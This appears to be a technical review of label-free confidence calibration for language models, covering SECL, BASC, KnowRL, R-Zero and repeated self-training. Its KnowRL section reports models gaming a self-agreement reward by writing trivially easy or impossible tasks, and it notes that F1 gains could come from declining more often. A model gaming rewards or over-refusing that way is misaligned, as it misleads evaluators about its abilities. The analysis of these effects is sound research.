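Hedna and colleagues selected the four models because the P(True) signal was better calibrated than stated confidence in each, and checking this requires correct answers. They also tested Qwen2.5 3B, where the signal was worse than stated confidence at every value of τ they tried (ECE 0.257 at best, against 0.247), so it gives SECL nothing useful to train that model on.

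They also set τ separately for each model, and this constant largely determines the overall confidence level. In the example above, the share was 0.4 with τ = 1. The same judgements give 0.47 with τ = 0.7, the value for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.27 with τ = 3, the value for Llama 3.1 8B. According to the paper, these values came from preliminary runs. For each model, the chosen value has the lowest ECE of the five compared, and computing ECE requires labels. With τ = 0.7 instead of 3, the signal for Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.234, slightly worse than that of the model's stated confidence.

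The labels probably don't account for all of the improvement. With τ = 1 for all four models, the signal's ECE would have been between 0.083 and 0.195, still better than stated confidence for each model. The paper does not report how SECL performs when trained on that version of the signal.

Three of the four datasets are multiple-choice, so people wrote the options that the frozen model compares, and one of them is always right. These options give the model outside information, though not labels, that it would not have when answering an open question. On GSM8K, where the model had to generate its own alternatives, the signal lost nearly all of its advantage over stated confidence in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For the three smaller models, the signal's AUROC was 0.59, 0.69 and 0.56, against 0.57, 0.66 and 0.56 for stated confidence.

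### A model whose P(True) ranked answers backwards

Qwen3-1.7B, another small Qwen model, did worse. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers from it to each of 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They split the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight and took the majority answer of each group, which gave 192,512 majority answers to evaluate.

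P(True) predicted correctness slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.47. Overall, 35.4% of the answers were right, but only 32.1% of the quarter with the highest P(True) were. The spread of answers within each group predicted correctness much better, with an AUROC of 0.71. Of the quarter of answers from the most unanimous groups, 59% were right.

Sakai and colleagues regard the failure as specific to this model and setup. They sampled at a high temperature of 1.5, and suggest that the model produced wrong answers that sounded confident and then judged them correct. Averaging P(True) over the eight samples in a group raised AUROC to 0.61, so the model's judgements contained some useful information. They also used plain P(True), whereas SECL compares alternatives.

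Training this model's confidence towards single readings of P(True) would have taught it to assign slightly higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. But on Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) was a usable signal even before normalisation, with an AUROC of 0.67. We can't tell which case applies from a model's unlabelled output.

### Two answers per question

Agreement is the other obvious signal, but measuring it accurately takes many answers to every question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* describes a cheaper method, called BASC, that needs as few as two:

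1. Draw two answers to each unlabelled question and record 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
2. Give each first answer a score. This can be its average token probability, or the output of a small classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether a second answer would match.
3. On questions not used to train the classifier, fit a rule that converts scores into confidence, using only the record of matches.
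4. For a new question, draw one answer, compute its score and apply the rule.

A single match is weak evidence about one question. But if 100 answers have similar scores and 70 of them match their partners, the average agreement at that score is about 0.7, so agreement doesn't need to be measured accurately for each question.

The rule in the third step comes from *isotonic regression*, which finds the best fit that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose six answers, in order of rising score, have the records 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third record is higher than the fourth, so the method replaces both with their average. The confidences become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new answer takes the confidence of the answer with the nearest score.

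On new questions of the same kind, BASC's confidence is guaranteed to approach agreement, though not necessarily correctness. The average gap between confidence and agreement shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6) × √(log n), where n is the number of questions used to fit the rule. This holds for any kind of question and any score, even a useless one. With a useless score, the rule would tend to give every answer the same average confidence. The guarantee is weak for practical numbers of questions. The gap can never exceed 1, and the expression is about 0.95 for 200 questions and 0.37 for a million, leaving aside a constant that the theorem does not specify.

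The experiments used five datasets and nine reasoning models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the datasets contain mathematics problems, and three contain factual or science questions. The table gives averages over 36 model-dataset pairs.

| Source of confidence | Labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.66 |
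| Stated confidence | No | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.64 |
| BASC on token probability | No | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.65 |
| BASC with classifier, two answers | No | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.69 |
| BASC with classifier, five answers | No | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.71 |
| Same procedure fitted to correctness | Yes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.73 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | No | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.84 |

BASC removed most of the calibration error that labels would have removed. In mathematics it almost matched the labelled version, with an ECE of about 0.045 compared with 0.038. On the other questions the labelled version had an ECE of 0.064, while BASC's was 0.094 with token probability and about 0.12 with the classifier. One would expect self-consistent errors to harm calibration most on these questions.

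As with SECL, the version that uses less compute was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.069 against 0.090 for the signal it was based on, agreement over 100 answers. Averaging probably explains this too. Token probability separates the answers poorly, so each confidence level mixes answers whose agreement is too high with others whose agreement is too low, and the errors partly cancel. Agreement over 100 answers was still far better for deciding which answers to trust.

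The classifier's contribution is better discrimination, with AUROC rising from 0.65 to 0.71 with five answers per training question. It did not need access to the model's activations. AUROC was still 0.71 when an outside model, Gemma 3 4B, encoded the question and response. The classifier apparently used only information available to any observer of the same text, which matches the earlier evidence on privileged access.

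Labels had little chance to influence BASC. The researchers fixed every setting in advance and used the same ones for all 36 pairs. A higher sampling temperature later looked slightly better in some cases, but they kept their original choice because they couldn't have identified the better one without labels. The method does rely on an outside language model to decide whether two factual answers mean the same thing.

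Calibration got worse when the test questions differed from the fitting questions, where the guarantee no longer applies. The table shows ECE when the researchers fitted BASC on some languages, or on one dataset, and tested it on others.

| Source of confidence | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New factual or science dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
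| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with classifier, two answers | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

When transferred between the two mathematics datasets, BASC on token probability was worse overall than doing nothing, and the version with the classifier was barely better. The link between a score and agreement may not hold for a new kind of question, and neither may the link between agreement and accuracy. Drawing fresh samples avoids relying on the first link because agreement is measured again each time.

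BASC also does not change the language model. It fits a calibrator, a separate rule that gives each answer a confidence score, so a user who asks the model how sure it is will get the same overconfident reply as before. These scores could in principle serve as training targets, but the paper does not test this.

### The base model as a reference

A chat model is usually less well calibrated than the base model it was trained from. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, therefore use the base model in place of labels. They first tried choosing one temperature for the chat model that made its probabilities match the base model's as closely as possible on unlabelled multiple-choice questions, but this made the chat model underconfident.

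Questions on which the two models choose different options distort the fit by raising the temperature for all the others. Suppose there are two options and the chat model gives B a probability of 0.95. If the base model also prefers B, at 0.75, a temperature of about 2.7 brings the chat model down to 0.75. But if the base model gives B only 0.3, the chat model cannot match it, because no temperature can lower B's probability below 0.5. The best fit is then an infinite temperature.

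Even if the chat model matched the base model's confidence perfectly, its confidence would be wrong, because the base model's confidence reflects the base model's accuracy. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on these the chat model is right 50% of the time and the base model 30%, the chat model is more accurate overall by 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04. Copying the base model's confidence would therefore leave the chat model underconfident by 0.04 on average.

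The solution is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option, then apply it to all questions. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, this lowered average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted with labels did slightly worse, at 0.098, perhaps because fitting each subject separately left few labels per subject. Questions on which the models disagree are probably harder, so a temperature fitted without them may leave the chat model overconfident on them.

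The reference model can be unrelated to the model being calibrated. With the Gemma 3 12B base model as reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. The data is then no longer self-generated, because the standard comes from another developer's model. Luo and colleagues' method also requires the base model to be well calibrated on the questions at hand. They confirmed this with labels on standard benchmarks, but a user with only unlabelled questions would have to assume it.

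The assumption looks doubtful for models that reason at length. BASC measured how probable the responses of five Qwen3 reasoning models were according to their base versions. With the reasoning included, the calibration error, measured by a form of ECE that gives large gaps extra weight, was between 0.22 and 0.33, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for agreement over 100 answers. Scoring only the final answer raised the error to between 0.41 and 0.66. AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.51, so at best the base model's confidence ranked the answers about as well as chance. The paper suggests that long chains of reasoning, and abilities the base model lacks, make the text too different from what the base model can assess.

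This test used the base model's confidence directly, on open questions, whereas Luo and colleagues fit a temperature. Their method takes only the overall confidence level from the base model and keeps the chat model's own probabilities for everything else. A base model that ranks answers badly would therefore harm their method less than one whose average confidence is too high or too low.

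## Can a model also write the questions that reveal its limits?

CoKE, SECL and BASC all take their questions from existing datasets, so people have already decided what to ask. A model that wrote its own questions could look for gaps in its knowledge of any subject, including those that no dataset covers. But it would then both choose the questions and judge whether they had revealed a gap.

*KnowRL*, by Sahil Kale and Devendra Singh Dhami, tries this with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The goal is to make a model better at judging which tasks it can do. (Ren, Qiao and colleagues gave the name *KnowRL* to a separate method, which trains models for factuality.)

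### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training repeats the following cycle up to 30 times:

1. A prompt shows the model three example tasks and asks for new ones that it is confident it can do. Ten to fifteen such requests produce 50 to 60 tasks.
2. The model judges each task eight times, reasoning briefly and then answering "feasible" or "infeasible".
3. Each task earns a reward equal to the share of the eight verdicts that match the majority.
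4. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the tasks and their rewards to update the model.
5. The same steps follow for tasks that the model is confident it cannot do.

In later cycles, the example tasks in the prompt can also come from earlier cycles, if the verdicts on them mostly agreed.

If six verdicts are "feasible" and two are "infeasible", the reward is 6/8 = 0.75. A tie gives the lowest possible reward, 0.5, and a model that chose each verdict by coin flip would average about 0.64. A model that always answers "infeasible" earns the maximum of 1 on every task, as does one that always answers "feasible". The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task, or on whether the verdict matches the kind of task the prompt requested.

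The reward also discourages the model from writing tasks near its limits. A request to translate a short sentence or to lift a piano will get a unanimous verdict, while a task the model manages about half the time is more likely to split the vote. Because the reward applies to the tasks, training favours writing ones that are obviously feasible or obviously infeasible, which are the least informative about where the limit lies.

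Kale and Dhami saw signs of this in spot checks. The models had begun to write very simple or very complicated tasks, with words that reliably produced agreement. The researchers responded with three filters:

- The first discards a task whose wording overlaps too much with that of an existing one.
- The second discards tasks containing words such as "image" or "video", which a text-only model easily recognises as infeasible.
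- The third discards tasks with high perplexity, meaning that the base model finds their wording improbable.

Keyword filters remove only the shortcuts that somebody has noticed. After 25 cycles, one of Llama's feasible tasks was to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French, and one of its infeasible tasks was to identify the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic mass extinction, with irrefutable evidence. Qwen's infeasible example was to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails, which a model should decline because it is harmful, even if it can do it. Neither infeasible task concerns a fact that one model has learned and another hasn't.

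The perplexity filter may even remove useful tasks. The small model trained on Classical Chinese had higher perplexity on invented events than on real ones, and obscure names probably raise perplexity too. If so, the filter tends to discard tasks about subjects at the limits of a model's knowledge.

People also had some influence on the training data. Each model's run started from 100 examples that the model had written, half of them feasible. The model attempted each feasible task three times, and graduate students checked the solutions. For each infeasible task, the model explained why it couldn't do it, and the researchers checked the explanation. These checks never serve as rewards, but the examples appear in the prompts and show the model what counts as feasible. The method is therefore not strictly label-free, though it needs very few labels.

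The published settings give a temperature of 0 for the judgements, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the method. At that setting, the eight verdicts on a task would almost always be identical, so nearly every task would earn a reward of 1 and training would barely favour one task over another. Either the listed setting is a mistake, or the improvement came from something other than differences in agreement.

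### Gains of six to ten points

Kale and Dhami tested the models every five cycles in two ways. In one test, from Kale and Nadadur, a model writes feasible and infeasible tasks and later judges again whether each is feasible. The other test used 1,000 questions from SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. The table gives each model's best score, which came at cycle 25 for Llama and cycle 30 for Qwen.

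| Test | Model | Before | Best | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written tasks (accuracy) | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.56% | 43.12% | 9.56 | 28% |
| Self-written tasks (accuracy) | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.22% | 48.29% | 9.07 | 23% |
| SelfAware (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.12% | 63.11% | 6.99 | 12% |
| SelfAware (F1) | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.17% | 68.29% | 6.12 | 10% |

The reported 28% gain is relative to a low starting score. In absolute terms, Llama improved by less than ten points and still failed the self-written test more often than it passed.

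Progress slowed early. On the self-written test, Llama gained 3.2 points in the first five cycles and 1.0 between cycles 20 and 25, then lost 0.1 by cycle 30. Qwen gained 0.3 points in its last five cycles. Kale and Dhami suggest that self-improvement may have a natural limit, or that it may need a stronger training signal to continue. They didn't have the computing power to go beyond 30 cycles.

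We can't use the late scores to distinguish between these explanations, or even to be sure there is a plateau. The researchers repeated the self-written test 250 times for each kind of task. If each repetition yielded one task, the standard error is about 2.2 points, larger than any of the late changes.

A third possible explanation is that the reward has a ceiling. Once nearly every task gets a unanimous verdict, nearly every task earns the maximum reward of 1, so training can barely raise the reward further, however many of the verdicts are wrong.

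### Consistent, or correct?

The self-written test measures something very close to what the training rewards. The trained model also writes its own test, so if training has taught it to write more clear-cut tasks, its score will rise even if it judges any given task just as it did before. A fairer comparison would have the trained and untrained models judge the same tasks, with somebody then checking which tasks each model could do.

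SelfAware avoids the first problem because its questions and labels are fixed. But its F1 score also depends on how often a model declines. Suppose a model declines a share f of the questions at random. Half of the questions are unanswerable, so precision is 0.5, recall is f, and

F1 = f / (f + 0.5).

F1 is 56% when f = 0.64, which matches Llama's score before training, and 63% when f = 0.86, which matches its best score. All of Llama's gain could therefore have come from declining more often, without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its best score is still below the 66.7% it would get by declining every question. Qwen finished 1.6 points above 66.7%, so its refusals can't have been entirely random. Separate figures for precision and recall would show how much of either model's gain came from telling the questions apart more accurately.

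Even a real improvement on SelfAware wouldn't show that a model had learned about gaps in its own knowledge, because the labels are the same for every model.

An answer key and the two trained models would be enough to test whether each model knows its own gaps. The test would use trivia questions that exactly one of the two original models can answer. If Llama has learned where its own knowledge ends, it should decline questions that only Qwen can answer more often than questions that only Llama can answer. Qwen should do the reverse. If both have learned only which types of question to avoid, they will tend to decline the same ones.

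Another control would be to train Llama on tasks that Qwen had written and judged. If Llama improved as much as it did with its own tasks, that would suggest that the self-generated data contained little that was specific to the model. Kale and Dhami compared their method only with the untrained models, so their results don't rule this out.

### Rewarding disagreement instead

A model would stay closer to its limits if it earned more for questions on which its answers disagree. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use this kind of reward to improve mathematical skill. They start with two copies of a base model. One, the Challenger, writes problems, and the other, the Solver, answers each problem ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

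1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

minus a penalty for repetitive problems. A vote split three to one would earn 0.5 before the penalty, compared with 0.75 in KnowRL. A unanimous vote earns nothing. The Solver then trains on problems for which three to seven of the ten answers agreed, with the most common answer as the answer key.

Huang and colleagues measured how often the most common answer was right, but they did not measure self-knowledge. They sampled 200 problems from each of three rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base and used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the answer key. They also tested the first-round Solver on all three sets to see whether the problems were getting harder.

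| Round | Accuracy of the first-round Solver | Accuracy of the self-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 47% | 63% |

The labels got worse as the problems got harder. The selection rule kept agreement between 0.3 and 0.7 in every round, but answers in that range were right much less often by the third round. This matters for any method that uses agreement as confidence. Confidence based on the relationship between agreement and accuracy in the first round would have been about 16 points too high in the third.

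GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a second check, which used labels from Google's Gemini, accuracy fell faster, from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third. Models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters all started at about 70% and fell to between 42% and 45% by the fourth round, so larger models in this range did not produce more reliable labels.

The labels were even less accurate when a single model wrote and solved the problems. Their accuracy was 63% in the first round and 33% in the third, compared with 71% and 49% for two separate copies. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it answers questions it wrote itself. They did not test this explanation, but KnowRL could have the same problem because it also uses one model for both jobs.

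Many of the later problems were also defective. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for longer on the same base model and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 problems from each round. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the problems that passed the selection rule were valid. The rule lowered the share because problems with missing or contradictory conditions also produce answers that disagree.

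Scattered answers can therefore mean that the model lacks a fact, that the calculation is difficult, or that the question has no answer. This confusion does less harm to a model learning when to decline than in R-Zero, which teaches the Solver to repeat the most common answer. But a model that trains mostly on broken questions will learn to recognise those rather than gaps in its knowledge.

The problems also became repetitive. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it missed much of this repetition and sorted the most common type into 22 separate groups. KnowRL's first filter also compares wording, so it could miss the same kind of repetition. By the tenth round of R-Zero, the most common answer was right for only 2% of the valid problems.

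To prevent this, Li and colleagues first train the model to reject invalid problems, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During self-play, the Challenger receives a lower reward when the Solver rejects its problems, and a frozen copy of the base model checks whether two problems are versions of the same task. From the fourth round onwards, more than 94% of the problems were valid. In the tenth round, the most common answer was still right for 55% of the valid problems.

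The model's ability to recognise invalid problems also improved during self-play. On 297 problems kept out of training, the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid ones rose from 65% to 73%. The researchers mixed some of the original labelled data into every round, so this gain was not label-free. By the end, the model rejected 86% of the invalid problems, but the average implies that it also wrongly rejected about 40% of the valid ones.

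In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes programming tasks, and a computer checks the solutions by running the code, so no majority vote is needed. These checks provide labels from outside the model, though they require no human work. Running code can't check answers to factual questions, such as a person's birthday.

### Facts that a model has never met

Even if a model wrote only valid and varied questions, they would miss some gaps in its knowledge, because they can cover only the names and ideas it has learned. The model can still find many gaps by combining familiar names with familiar kinds of fact. For example, it can write a question about when an obscure person was born without having learned the date. But it is unlikely to write a question about who won a boxing match that its training text never mentioned.

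Models also have trouble finding the gaps within their reach. *Into the Unknown* (Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko, 2024) describes a search for "points in the unknown", single facts that a model lacks. The model answered each question once at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. A separate language model then scored how far the ten answers contradicted the first, from 0 to 1, and questions that scored above 0.5 were marked as unknown.

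They compared four ways of getting questions:

- **Gap requested:** the model proposes topics, then writes a question that it believes it cannot answer.
- **Question words:** the model proposes topics, then writes questions beginning with "who", "what", "when", "where", "why" and "how".
- **Random topics:** software picks neighbouring topics at random from a prepared collection, and the model writes a question about them.
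- **Trending searches:** the topics come from Google Trends.

The first three methods produced 3,000 questions per model, and the fourth produced 576. The table shows the share of questions marked as unknown for the four instruction-trained models that could reliably write a short question.

| Model | Gap requested | Question words | Random topics | Trending searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Chat 7B | 4% | 8% | 18% | 12% |
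| Mistral 7B Instruct | 29% | 17% | 31% | 26% |
| Phi-3 Small (7.4B) | 9% | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 8% | 21% | 36% | 47% |

When asked for a question they couldn't answer, three of the four models wrote one less than 10% of the time. They did so more often when they wrote ordinary questions about topics they chose, and more often still when the topics were random. Mistral did better than the others when asked for a question it couldn't answer, but it also repeated itself the most, and only 39% of those questions were distinct. With random topics, at least 94% of each model's questions were distinct.

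These shares measure how often a model's answers contradict each other, so the method misses errors that a model repeats consistently, as Ferdinan and colleagues acknowledge. The models may therefore have found some gaps that the method did not detect.

The researchers then trained two of the models on GPT-4o's answers to the unknown questions generated from random topics. Mistral's average contradiction score on these questions fell from 0.73 to 0.30, but its correctness score rose only from 0.19 to 0.30. Phi-3 Mini's contradiction score fell from 0.73 to 0.38, while its correctness score stayed at 0.39. The training had largely made the models more consistent without making them more correct. A second search with the same method would probably miss many of the gaps that the first one found.

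### Outside text as a source of questions

A document can supply facts that a model would not write questions about on its own. In Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024), *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions from 1,000 Wikipedia articles. One asks for the lead single from Fiona Apple's fifth album that won a Grammy award in 2021. A model that had never encountered the album would be unlikely to write this question without the article.

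To find out which questions a model can't answer, Yeo and colleagues compare its answers with and without the relevant passage:

1. The model answers each question several times with the passage and several times without it.
2. If the answers with the passage contradict one another, the question is discarded as unreliable.
3. If the answers without the passage contradict the main answer with it, the question counts as unknown.
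4. Training then favours the answer with the passage over the most contradictory answer without it.

On the Fiona Apple question, Llama 2 7B correctly answered "Shameika" when given the passage, but answered "Criminal" without it. The method marked 72% of the questions as unknown to TinyLlama 1.1B, 41% as unknown to Llama 2 7B and 39% as unknown to Llama 2 13B.

Training on only these selected questions also preserved what the models already knew. Llama 2 7B averaged 53.1% on five standard benchmarks before this stage, 53.3% after training on the selected questions, and 50.9% after training on all the questions.

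A further experiment removed the passages. Training then favoured the answer that least contradicted the model's other answers, so the training signal came entirely from the model. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 200 new questions before and after this stage of training, and judged which were more truthful.

| Model | With passages: better / worse | Without passages: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
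| TinyLlama 1.1B | 54% / 16% | 35% / 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% / 10% | 25% / 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37% / 12% | 27.5% / 28.5% |

Without the passages, the gain shrank for the smallest model and nearly disappeared for the other two. Yeo and colleagues suggest that larger models' answers vary less, which leaves less difference between the best and worst to learn from. GPT-3.5 still wrote the questions from Wikipedia, so even this version had outside help in choosing what the questions covered.

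A stronger model can also write the questions. In Wang and Lu (2026), *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, it questions models of 6 or 7 billion parameters and receives a reward when the uncertainty of their answers changes sharply from one question to the next. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses copies of the same model to write and solve the questions, but gives them access to a search engine. Its training needs no human-written questions or answers, though the facts come from the documents the search finds.

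Yeo's and Ferdinan's groups both use the unknown questions to teach a model the missing facts. Ferdinan and colleagues also propose, but do not test, using them to teach the model to say "I don't know". Mistral's original answers were close to GPT-4o's for 283 of 922 distinct questions that their method marked as unknown to Mistral. Training Mistral to decline all 922 would therefore have taught it to withhold a roughly correct answer almost a third of the time.

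## What does repeated self-training do to a model's confidence?

KnowRL and R-Zero train a model for several rounds, each time on output from the previous round's model. A small error in the model's confidence could therefore grow with every round. Whether it does depends on the kind of training. A model can learn to imitate all its own answers, or it can be rewarded for those that match the majority.

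### Imitation has no effect on average

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) explains why a model that trains on its own answers need not become more confident in them, even though fine-tuning a model on an answer makes that answer more probable.

Let p(y) be the model's probability for answer y, and let θ be one of its parameters. Training on y moves θ in proportion to the gradient ∂ ln p(y)/∂θ. If the training answers are exact samples from the model, each y appears with probability p(y), so the average gradient is

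Σ p(y) · ∂ ln p(y)/∂θ = Σ ∂p(y)/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ p(y) = 0.

The first step holds because ∂ ln p(y)/∂θ is (∂p(y)/∂θ)/p(y), so the p(y) in front cancels. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for every value of θ.

In a simpler version of the rodeo question, a model answers Idaho with probability 0.7 and Texas with probability 0.3, and a single parameter z sets the balance, with p(Idaho) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training on Idaho pushes z up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training on Texas pushes it down by 0.7. The model generates Idaho more often, but each Idaho answer moves z less, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, regardless of which state is right.

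The identity holds only on average, so chance will still raise or lower a model's confidence when it trains on a limited number of samples. But a steady rise over many rounds must come from some departure from exact sampling, which two common practices introduce.

The first is *top-p* sampling, which discards the least probable tokens. With the usual setting of 0.95, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the model gave Idaho a probability of 0.96, the software would pick Idaho every time. Each sample would push z up by 0.04, and the rare Texas samples that would otherwise push it down by 0.96 would never appear. The effect grows with training, because a more confident model has more tokens above the cut-off.

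The second is fitting each answer twice. On the second pass, the answer is no longer a fresh sample, because the first pass has already made the model more likely to give it. With a step size of 1, a first pass on Idaho raises its probability from 0.7 to 0.76, so the second pass pushes up by only 0.24. A first pass on Texas lowers Idaho to 0.54, so the second pass pushes down by 0.54. The average second push is 0.7 × 0.241 − 0.3 × 0.537, or about 0.008, which slightly favours the answer that was already more likely.

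### Five rounds on Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit and colleagues measured these effects on Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off. In each of five rounds, the model gave one answer to each of 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then trained twice on those answers, with no grading or filtering. The researchers tested every version of the model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions from a variant of MMLU, and read its confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. They ran the whole five-round process three times.

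The original model had an average confidence of 0.963 but only 57.3% accuracy. Its confidence could hardly rise, and any training that lowered it would have reduced expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers therefore calibrated the model first, by fitting a temperature on half of the labeled test questions. They applied the same temperature to the later versions and used the other half to measure how far average confidence had moved away from accuracy.

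After five rounds, accuracy had gone from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, changes that could both be due to chance. But average confidence now exceeded accuracy by 0.049. The most confident fifth of the answers (120 of 600), which a person would be least likely to check, also became less reliable. Their accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, which means about 24 errors instead of 16. AUROC barely reflects this drop because it gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers.

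Calibration worsened only slightly. With the original temperature, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.090 at the end, and refitting the temperature with labels lowered it only to 0.089.

To find out why confidence rose, the researchers tracked the entropy of the model's token probabilities as it wrote its training answers. Entropy, which semantic entropy is based on, measures how spread out these probabilities are. It fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117. The table shows how much entropy each version of the loop kept per round.

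| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Top-p sampling, each answer fitted twice | 79.5% |
| Exact sampling, each answer fitted twice | 85.6% |
| Top-p sampling, half of the answers fitted twice | 88.1% |
| Top-p sampling, each answer fitted once | 94.4% |
| Exact sampling, each answer fitted once | 100.3% |

When both departures were removed, entropy stayed flat, as the identity predicts, though the researchers ran this version only once. They attribute most of the sharpening to repetition. Part of the benefit of a single pass comes from training less, since fitting half of the answers twice takes as many updates as a single pass and also keeps more entropy than the standard loop.

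The model that kept all of its entropy on the training questions still ended up underconfident by 0.073 on the multiple-choice test. The identity applies only to the answers the model trains on, so it doesn't guarantee stable confidence on other kinds of question.

### Remedies for overconfidence

Some remedies change the training loss. *Truncated cross-entropy* ignores tokens the model already gives a probability above 0.9. *Focal loss* multiplies the penalty on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability, so high-probability tokens count less but aren't ignored. An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probability across more tokens. Other remedies change the data, either by drawing two exact samples per question or by replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset, which are outside labels.

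| Training | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.711 | about 0 | 0.867 |
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.800 |
| Each answer fitted once | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.883 |
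| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.881 |

A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept overall confidence about right, but none clearly improved discrimination. Focal loss and two exact samples improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. Reference answers, the standard defence against degradation in repeated self-training, caused the most underconfidence.

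The result for two exact samples is the most interesting for label-free training, because that model was trained only on its own ungraded answers and still ended with a higher AUROC than it started with. One plausible reason is that when the two samples disagree, training on both lowers the model's confidence only on questions where its answers vary. However, the gain over the starting model is only 0.031, and the researchers did not test whether it was significant. They tested the 0.038 difference from the standard loop instead. For focal loss, they could not rule out that the gain came from training less.

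Filtering by confidence made calibration worse. When the model trained only on the more confident half of its answers, it ended up overconfident by 0.046, while training on a random half left it almost calibrated (−0.003). This was a single run, but the result is unsurprising because the filter removes the less confident answers that would have kept the model's confidence lower.

### Entropy matching

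Changing the temperature is enough to correct an error in a model's overall confidence level. Sumit and colleagues found a way to choose the new temperature without labelling more questions. Their method, *entropy matching*, adapts Luo and colleagues' use of the base model as a reference. Suppose the calibrated starting model's option probabilities have an average entropy of 1.0 on a set of unlabelled questions, and a round of training lowers that average to 0.8 at the same temperature. Entropy matching raises the trained model's temperature until the average is 1.0 again.

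For every training method in the table, entropy matching gave an ECE within 0.010 of the one obtained by refitting the temperature with labels. After focal loss, it lowered ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 with labels. AUROC was then 0.750, against 0.699 for the standard loop after the same correction, so combining focal loss with entropy matching improved discrimination and reversed most of the loss of calibration. Entropy matching did less well after label smoothing, which mixes a little probability for every other token into the training targets. ECE was then 0.102, against 0.081 when the temperature was refitted with labels. On Qwen3-8B, where training on reference answers alone had raised ECE to 0.247, entropy matching lowered it to 0.057.

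The researchers still used labels to calibrate the starting model, because entropy matching can preserve calibration but not create it. Entropy matching also assumes that the right level of confidence stays the same, which was nearly true here because accuracy hardly changed. If training had raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.70, restoring the old entropy would have left the model underconfident.

The comparison of remedies used one small model, 600 multiple-choice questions and three runs per method, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The loop had no reward or filter that could have improved the model's answers, so it isolates the effect of imitation but doesn't show what happens when a model is also learning to solve problems.

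### Revising answers over several rounds

The earlier *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more severe overconfidence, but most of its experiments did not change the model's parameters. Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 answered MMLU questions, wrote feedback on their own answers and revised them, over several rounds. ECE generally rose, and by the fifth round the most confident answers were less accurate than in the first. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models judge their own answers too favourably, so a model could gain confidence from its own feedback without gaining any evidence.

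We can't tell from ECE how much of this came from a change in the overall confidence level and how much from a loss of discrimination. Some of it may instead come from falling accuracy. Llama became less accurate over the rounds when it revised its answers without step-by-step reasoning, which would raise an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stayed the same.

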